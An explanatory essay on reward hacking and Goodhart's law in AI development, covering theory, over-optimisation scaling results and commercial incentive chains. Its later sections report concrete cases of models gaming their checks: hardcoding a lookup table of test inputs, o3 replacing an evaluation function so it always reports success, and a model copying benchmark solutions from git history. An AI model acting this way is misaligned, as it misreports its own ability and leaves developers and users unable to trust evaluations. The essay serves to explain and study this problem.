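# Incentive misspecification in AI development: how AI systems and their developers game what they are rewarded for

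## What is a misspecified incentive, and who can exploit one?

An incentive is misspecified when someone can earn the reward without bringing about what its designer wanted. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence (AI) and occurs in insurance offices, universities and armies. In AI, it can affect both models and their developers. Developers train models partly by rewarding some behaviours over others, and the developers themselves work for rewards from customers, investors and governments.

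OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a simple case from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other players. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward finishing. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough, and they trained a program to increase it. The program ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course in the normal way.

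Finishing the race was the *intended goal*, which is what the person or body setting an incentive wants to happen. The game score was the *proxy measure*, which is what they measure and reward instead. Circling in the lagoon was *gaming*, which means raising a proxy measure in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Gaming by an AI model, in training or in a test, is called *reward hacking*, though some authors prefer *specification gaming*.

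The program worked as written. In *Specification gaming*, a review from the AI company DeepMind that drew on about 60 such cases, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the fault to the task description, not the learning algorithm. The behavior in the lagoon is even a good result for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm can raise a score. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so the same slightly wrong reward can become more of a problem as algorithms improve.

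### Where a model's score comes from

The boat program learned by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, and a set of reward signals rates each one. An update then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, so what OpenAI's staff want from an answer affects this stage only through the ratings.

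The rating comes from a *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person. A program can often grade computer code by running unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code returns the right output. Conversation is harder to grade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a helpful answer should be accurate, polite, honest about uncertainty, short in some cases and detailed in others, and that no simple rule captures all this. People can recognise a better answer when they see one, but their time costs money and training needs a huge number of ratings. So developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer, and use its predictions as the ratings.

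*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how they do it. Because people give inconsistent marks, the developers show them two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Call the prompt x, the preferred response y and the other one y′. The reward model assigns each response a number, r(x, y) and r(x, y′), and training usually adjusts the model to shrink this quantity:

−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

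Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would choose y. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points for y gives about 88 percent. The quantity shrinks as the reward model scores the human favourite further above the other response. After enough comparisons, the reward model can rate responses that no person will read.

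The developer then trains the language model to raise its average proxy reward, but cares about a true reward that nobody can compute directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of this approach, that raising a good proxy should also raise the true reward. Often it does, but the premise can fail because a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems earn rewards for raising it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

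A careful designer can sometimes avoid misspecifying an incentive, but it is easy to leave out a necessary condition. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Relying on human judgement avoids the need to list such conditions, but people can misjudge what they see. In another experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the person rating it took this for a grasp.

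### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In economics and law, a *principal* wants something done, and an *agent* earns a reward for doing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Nobody can write a contract that aligns the two parties perfectly, because it would have to fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to write down, and leave out a few because no court could verify them. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, which makes misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

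The management scholar Steven Kerr had collected human examples in a 1975 paper. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much, and new employees soon picked up an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also describes universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications.

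Kerr reports that court-appointed psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 incapacity proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. This suggests that the fees influenced the findings but doesn't prove it, because Kerr gives no figure for a county with a flat fee, and most people who reach such a hearing may be incapacitated.

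Kerr attributes this partly to managers' attraction to simple, quantifiable standards and to behaviour they can easily see. Kerr also allowed that some cases may involve hypocrisy, where the rewarder is getting exactly what it wants and the official goal is for show. This hardly applies to the boat race, where the researchers had no use for a boat going in circles. It could apply to companies, so an outsider cannot assume that a company's mission statement gives its intended goal.

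*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) disputed that these reward systems were follies. It argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. This is a fair defence of a university, which needs both research and teaching, but a weaker one of the insurance company, which had no reason to want overpayments.

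### The chain of incentives in AI

An AI model is the last agent in a chain of principals and agents. The company in the middle answers to two principals at once, and its managers and engineers are in turn principals to those below them.

| Who sets the reward | Who earns it | Intended goal | Typical proxy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and its regulators | The company | AI that is safe and useful | Published test results and safety documents |
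| Investors | The company | Lasting value | Revenue, number of users, growth |
| The company's managers | Its staff | A product that serves its users | Daily users, return rate, evaluation scores |
| The staff | The model | Correct, honest, helpful answers | Reward-model scores, user ratings, unit tests |

The public sees little of a model's development and relies heavily on what the company publishes. OpenAI, for instance, describes the safety tests for its big launches in documents called system cards. Buyers and journalists also look at scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

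Investors watch different numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, described a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, then $500 billion. Success partly meant continually increasing the number of people who used and paid for ChatGPT. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would also face new pressure for profits ahead of its stock market listing, which would test its commitment to put humanity's benefit first.

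Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. In October of that year, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, sent all employees an urgent message about competition, with a link to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the return rate by saying that people come back to something useful. That makes it a reasonable proxy for usefulness, though people also come back to things that do them no good.

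The last link is the training of the model. In spring 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The 5 percent goal came half a year later, so it cannot have caused this change, and neither account traces the signal to investors. But the two incentives favour the same thing, because an answer that pleases a user may bring both a thumbs-up and another visit.

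### How far the likeness goes

For both a model in training and a company in a market, a process searches for whatever raises a proxy that differs from the goal. This is enough to make gaming likely, and it is why the economics of contracts can be useful for understanding training.

The first difference is that law, custom and conscience fill the gaps in a person's contract, but not in a robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not take vases into account. A person paid per box, under a contract that also leaves out vases, would walk round it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad name or feeling ashamed.

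Companies have some of this too. Their managers can foresee consequences and make promises, courts can hold them to account, and customers can remember how they behaved. Some also take on special duties, as Anthropic does by being a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this legal form obliges it to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, a duty that models don't have. But intentions can also help a company exploit a rule, because its lawyers can look for the loophole before the rule takes effect, whereas the boat program found its lagoon by trial and error.

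A model's habits come from its training. When a loophole earns a high score, the update strengthens whatever behaviour exploited it, whether or not anything in the model resembles a wish for points. The robot in the vase example is a crude case compared with language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including norms about vases. But knowing a norm evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Rogero reports that present-day models sometimes cheat on tests while referring, in their written reasoning, to the instruction that forbids it.

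### Gaming, error, inability and fraud

Many bad results under an incentive come from lack of ability or from error, not from gaming. A boat that cannot steer lacks ability, and it does badly both in the race and on points. A boat that steers well but misjudges one bend has made an error, which gains it nothing. In gaming, the proxy rises while an independent check on the goal shows no matching gain. In Kerr's insurance office, a clerk who overpaid because he misread a doctor's form had made a mistake, while a clerk who overpaid every doubtful claim to keep complaints down was gaming the measure. In training, a mistake can turn into gaming, because if a grader happens to give it a high score, the next update makes it more likely.

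Surprising solutions are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played to the astonishment of human experts and which proved pivotal in winning the game. Both met a specification in an unexpected way, but only Move 37 served what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only if pursuing the proxy makes results on the true objective worse. A loophole that raises the score without changing those results would not count as reward hacking under this test, but it is still gaming in the broader sense, because the score is no longer informative about the true objective.

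Gaming an incentive becomes fraud when it involves deliberate deception. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a car repair shop that paid its mechanics for completed repairs, which led the mechanics to mislead customers about what needed fixing. A professor who neglects students to write papers also pursues the reward at the expense of the goal, but deceives no one. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes only its most flattering benchmark results is gaming, while one that knowingly invents a result to win customers is committing fraud.

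A model's intent is much harder to establish, and for some purposes this isn't necessary. In late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described how models cheat on evaluations. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better. This is the right standard for a test because a score earned through a loophole misrepresents what the model can do. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that is important for real-world use.

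## Why does pushing on an imperfect measure make results worse?

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A central bank may see that two quantities have moved together for years, set targets for one to steer the other, and then find that the link between them has weakened. Goodhart's observation became known as Goodhart's law. Its more familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

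Neither wording implies that results must get worse. A measure can lose some accuracy and still be worth following. It does harm only if performance on the goal falls while the measure rises. Whether that happens depends on what kind of flaw the measure has and how hard people or systems push on it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal.

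| Kind | What breaks the link | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, so high scores are partly luck | The answer with the highest reward-model score is usually one that the reward model overrates |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the link | Longer answers were better in the training data, so the model writes far longer ones than anybody wants |
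| Causal | Measure and goal share a cause, and raising the measure directly leaves the goal where it was | Well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
| Adversarial | Another party, with a different goal, acts on the measure | A model rewrites the unit tests that grade its code |

The regressional kind is the mildest, but also the hardest to escape because almost every measure contains some noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. A coach who knows roughly how well height predicts ability can allow for this by expecting less of the tallest recruit than height alone would suggest.

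Extremal failures are harder to foresee because the measure may work well over the whole tested range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare them to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Reward models fail in a similar way. As training goes on, a language model drifts towards kinds of answers that were rare in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the scores of these answers.

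Answer length can fail as a measure of quality in both the extremal and the causal way. The failure is extremal if extra detail helps readers up to about 300 words and then bores them, because a reward model that has only seen short answers will misjudge long ones. If length never helped and only correlated with the writer's knowledge, the failure is causal, and even the first word of padding doesn't improve the answer.

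An adversarial failure needs a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill for the payment. They relate this kind of failure to social scientist Donald Campbell's law, which holds that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more corruption it attracts.

### Picking the best of 1,000

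The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus a random error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Because value and error vary by the same amount, each contributes half of a score on average, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Their variances of 1 add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. The top-scoring answer's true value averages half of that, about 2.3.

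A developer who quotes the winner's score therefore overstates its value by a factor of two, and a company that tests many private versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits from the same effect. But the winner is still a good answer, since a random one would be worth 0 on average and even choosing with a perfect measure would have yielded one worth only about 3.2. With a million candidates, the top score would average about 6.9 and the winner's value about 3.4, so both the overstatement and the value grow.

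Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, the expected true value is:

score × Var(value) / ( Var(value) + Var(error) )

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, its variance is 4 and only a fifth of the score reflects true value. This noisier measure raises the top score among 1,000 answers to about 7.2 but lowers the winner's value to about 1.4. A higher score still means a higher expected value, and selecting harder never does worse than not selecting at all.

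This reassuring result depends on the shape of the errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect becomes strong, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

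A quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) uses this standard definition. A human rater's errors are mostly small, but a grader with rare bugs that cause enormous errors, such as awarding a million points for an empty file, has heavy-tailed errors. When heavy-tailed quantities add up to something extreme, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of the total. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the highest-scoring answer among a great many will almost certainly owe its score to a bug, and its true value may be no better than average.

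Much of this theory assumes that the measure's error is independent of the goal, but real errors often depend on it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version without that assumption.

### Paying for only part of the job

A measure can also be accurate about one part of a job and leave out the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. Earlier economic models could not represent this dispute because they covered only how hard an agent, such as a teacher, would work at a single task. When an agent has several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention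 among them.

Suppose an AI developer divides ten units of effort between visible performance, x, and safety, y, which no customer can measure. The product's value to society is √(xy), so it is worthless without both. An even split gives a value of √(5 × 5) = 5. Seven units of performance and three of safety give about 4.6, and nine and one give 3. If customers pay for performance alone, the developer earns most by putting all ten units into performance, which doubles measured performance compared with the even split but reduces the product's value to zero. The loss grows with each unit moved out of safety. The first two units lower the value by only about 0.4, but the last lowers it by 3.

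Tying less of the developer's pay to measured performance would help. With a flat fee, the developer gains nothing by favouring x and may as well divide its effort the way the customer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result like this for a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, the best contract of the simple kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed.

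The proof assumes that effort moves freely between tasks, so that the agent cares only about the total, and that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend the second assumption by pointing out that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit. In less extreme cases, they conclude that incentives should be weaker, not absent. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the others competing for the same attention become harder to measure, and strengthens if the activities help each other, for example if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach students to think.

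They also suggest dividing up the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. For an AI company, this is a reason not to pay safety staff according to product growth. Training a model less hard on the measured reward has a similar effect to weakening an employee's incentives. It preserves more of the behaviour that the model learned earlier by imitation, which helps only if that behaviour was good.

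Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. In their model, the grader measures only some of the qualities of an AI's work. The AI behaves as if it gives some weight to both the grader's reward and the developer's real goals, which it has partly absorbed. They prove that if the grader's reward has any weight, the AI puts at most the ideal effort, and usually less, into the ungraded qualities, and the overall result falls short of the best possible. This holds for any training method, so they call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a bug.

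Wang and Huang also predict that reward hacking by AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, will get worse without limit as the number of tools grows. Each tool adds something to check, and so may each pair of tools, because the output of one becomes the input of the next. If all pairs interact, 10 tools produce 55 qualities to check and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of these qualities in the smaller system but only 10 percent in the larger one. The argument assumes that every quality needs its own check and that each check takes some minimum amount of resources. This is debatable, because one test of whether the finished product works can catch faults in many pairs of tools at once. A count of unchecked qualities also doesn't show how much they matter.

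In the √(xy) example, neglecting safety can at worst make the product worthless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a setting in which neglect can do unlimited harm. The reward covers only some of the attributes the principal cares about, and resources are scarce. They give the exact conditions under which endlessly optimising such a reward makes overall utility arbitrarily low. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that the result only applies where each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit and requires giving up more of everything else. Under those conditions, an agent that has already gained most of the benefit from the rewarded attributes keeps giving up more and more of the others for tiny gains.

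### The rise and fall of true reward

In practice, optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt. The first two each appear 49 percent of the time. The first has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the second has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third appears only 2 percent of the time and has the lowest quality, 0.4, but a superficial feature inflates its reward to 0.64, the highest of the three. A developer who checked the reward against ordinary outputs would see little wrong, because the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88.

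Now suppose the developer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method known as *best-of-n sampling*. The average quality of the output it keeps is:

| Outputs drawn | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Picking the highest-reward output from a few draws usually gives the best output rather than the mediocre one, but many draws nearly always include the bad output, which is then picked because it has the highest reward. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a proxy so far that the intended goal stops improving or gets worse.

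Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they instead used the scores of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

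They measured how far optimisation had gone by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. This is the average of log(p/q) over the answers that the trained model writes, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model, q is its probability under the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the two models behave identically. A model that always gave the third output in the example above, which the starting model gave 2 percent of the time, would have a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. For best-of-n sampling the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

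Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gold reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed two simple formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how much it hurts later. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. With reinforcement learning, the decline is more gradual, and the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

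In the selection calculation, the largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows roughly as log n, so a gain from pure selection should rise in proportion to d, the square root of that divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. But normal noise can't make the gold reward fall, and they think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the fall.

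Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and so held up better under optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is in tension with the expectation that more capable models exploit a flawed reward more, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. Their gold reward also leaves out the error that arises when human raters prefer an answer that only looks right.

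The same pattern appears in newer methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. They measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

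Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one for a model in which the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution and the developer learns about them only through M pairwise comparisons. In this model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Developers can use this to decide when to stop optimising, because once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more useful information and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The achievable gain also grows slowly with more data. By the simple formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent.

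The experiment on the effect of data used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with no noise in the labels, the square root of log M, where M is the amount of data, accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward, against 57.1 percent for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M accounted for 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The results are convincing evidence that returns to data diminish fast, but for that proxy they give little reason to prefer one slow curve over the other. Like the work it builds on, the experiment is also limited because no human judged the answers.

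Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues identify a deeper problem when the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a grader might have bugs that let one answer in a trillion score at least a million points. A model could behave exactly as before 99.9 percent of the time and give one of these answers in the remaining 0.1 percent. Its average score would rise by about 1,000 with no benefit to users, but its KL divergence would be no more than 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.03, so the penalty would be negligible.

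This trick fails when errors are normally distributed, because extreme scores become rare so quickly that the KL penalty for reaching them grows faster than the scores. Kwa and colleagues show that such bad solutions exist when errors are heavy-tailed, but training may not find them, since an answer that turns up once in a trillion attempts may never appear in training.

### Can a proxy be impossible to exploit?

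Skalse and colleagues examined whether developers can find a simplified reward that never misleads. They define a proxy as *hackable* if some change in behaviour would increase the expected proxy reward while decreasing the expected true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot just chooses which rooms to clean. This proxy gives some better and worse choices the same score, but never scores a worse choice above a better one.

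This no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this plan earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, so the worse plan now scores higher on the proxy.

The main theorem generalizes this to the set of all policies, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that may include chance. An unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give all of them the same reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if two such sums rank policies differently at all, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Excluding policies that do badly on the proxy does not help, because the theorem still applies to the rest.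 The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

This theorem does not show that hacking is likely, because it applies to any pair of policies, however unlikely a model is to learn them. Skalse and colleagues mention the possibility of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a robot would do great good but neglect the dishes, which makes "clean dishes" a hackable reward without giving us a reason to worry about dishwashing robots. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking.

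*Correlated Proxies* (2024), the source of Laidlaw's stricter test for reward hacking, takes a more practical approach. It starts from a base policy, such as one the developer already has, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Optimisation counts as hacking if it breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. The example with three outputs meets this definition by 20 draws, when average quality has fallen just below its starting level. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains a policy against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies, since a developer rarely knows which one is closest to the true reward.

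### Why no reward can list everything

These difficulties would disappear if a developer could write a complete reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is no more feasible than writing a complete contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies their argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to work through. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, every prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers that are 100 pieces long. A reward model has to score them all from perhaps a few hundred thousand comparisons, so nearly all its ratings are extrapolations.

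Parties to a contract also leave some gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or one side may gain from keeping quiet about an issue. Developers do something like renegotiation when they find a loophole and change the reward for the next round of training. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a principal who can update the proxy over time gets better results, which supports this practice. Strategic silence has no obvious equivalent in training, but it may well occur between a company and its regulator. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should look for the best design given that the reward will always differ from the goal.

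How much harm the remaining difference does may depend on how capable the agent is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent's choices lead to catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large number of bits of information about what the designer wants. By catastrophe, they mean results well below what random behaviour would achieve. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a code change accepted, so the danger comes from its competence.

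The proof by Marklund and colleagues depends on the assumption that almost all the outcomes an optimiser might aim for are nearly worthless to people, so that maximising an arbitrary reward would be disastrous. Even if the proof is correct, it may not describe real systems, which don't know their environment perfectly and rarely maximise anything as thoroughly as the proof assumes. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

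### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Sometimes the measure is the same as the goal. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program rewarded for winning has no gap between measure and goal to exploit, however strong it becomes. When there is a gap, its effect depends on the errors in the measure. Kwa and colleagues show that when misspecification is mild enough, the true value can keep rising without limit as optimisation continues, even though it stays below the score.

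A short list of options also helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true reward. A company that chooses among five finished models is therefore safer than one that uses training to search through every behaviour a network can produce. But the theorem doesn't identify that proxy, and the one the company has may still be hackable. Leaving a quality out of the measure does little damage if pursuing that quality takes no effort away from what is measured. For example, organising code clearly may also make it easier to get the code to pass its tests.

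For most AI training, the most useful safeguard is to limit how far the proxy is optimized. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimizing imperfect reward models increased the gold reward considerably before reducing it. Marklund and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score usually keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. To find the peak, developers need a separate check on the goal, such as fresh human ratings, but they used a proxy in the first place because those ratings are expensive.

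## How do AI models game their rewards and tests?

A language model working as an agent has far more ways to earn a score without doing the work than the boat program in CoastRunners, which could do little more than steer. The model can read files, run commands, search the web and sometimes edit the code that grades it. Most documented cases come from programming, where developers rely on automatic tests and can review every command the model ran.

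### Five ways to raise a score

The crudest method is *special-casing*, or writing code that gives the right output for the tested inputs but few others. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

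A model that can access its grader may alter it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to solve programming-contest problems. The model replaced the evaluation function with one that always reports success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem and scored 100 percent.

Other models look up the answers to a test. One Monday, staff at the AI company Poolside discovered that a model in training had gained 20 percent over the weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the jump to the git history, a project's record of changes, which still contained programmers' solutions to the benchmark problems. Because this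 happened during training, every successful lookup earned a reward and made the next one more likely.

NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent uses information that it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug might copy the published fix, which a programmer facing a new bug could not do. The web is a common source of contamination because many benchmarks are public. NIST reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

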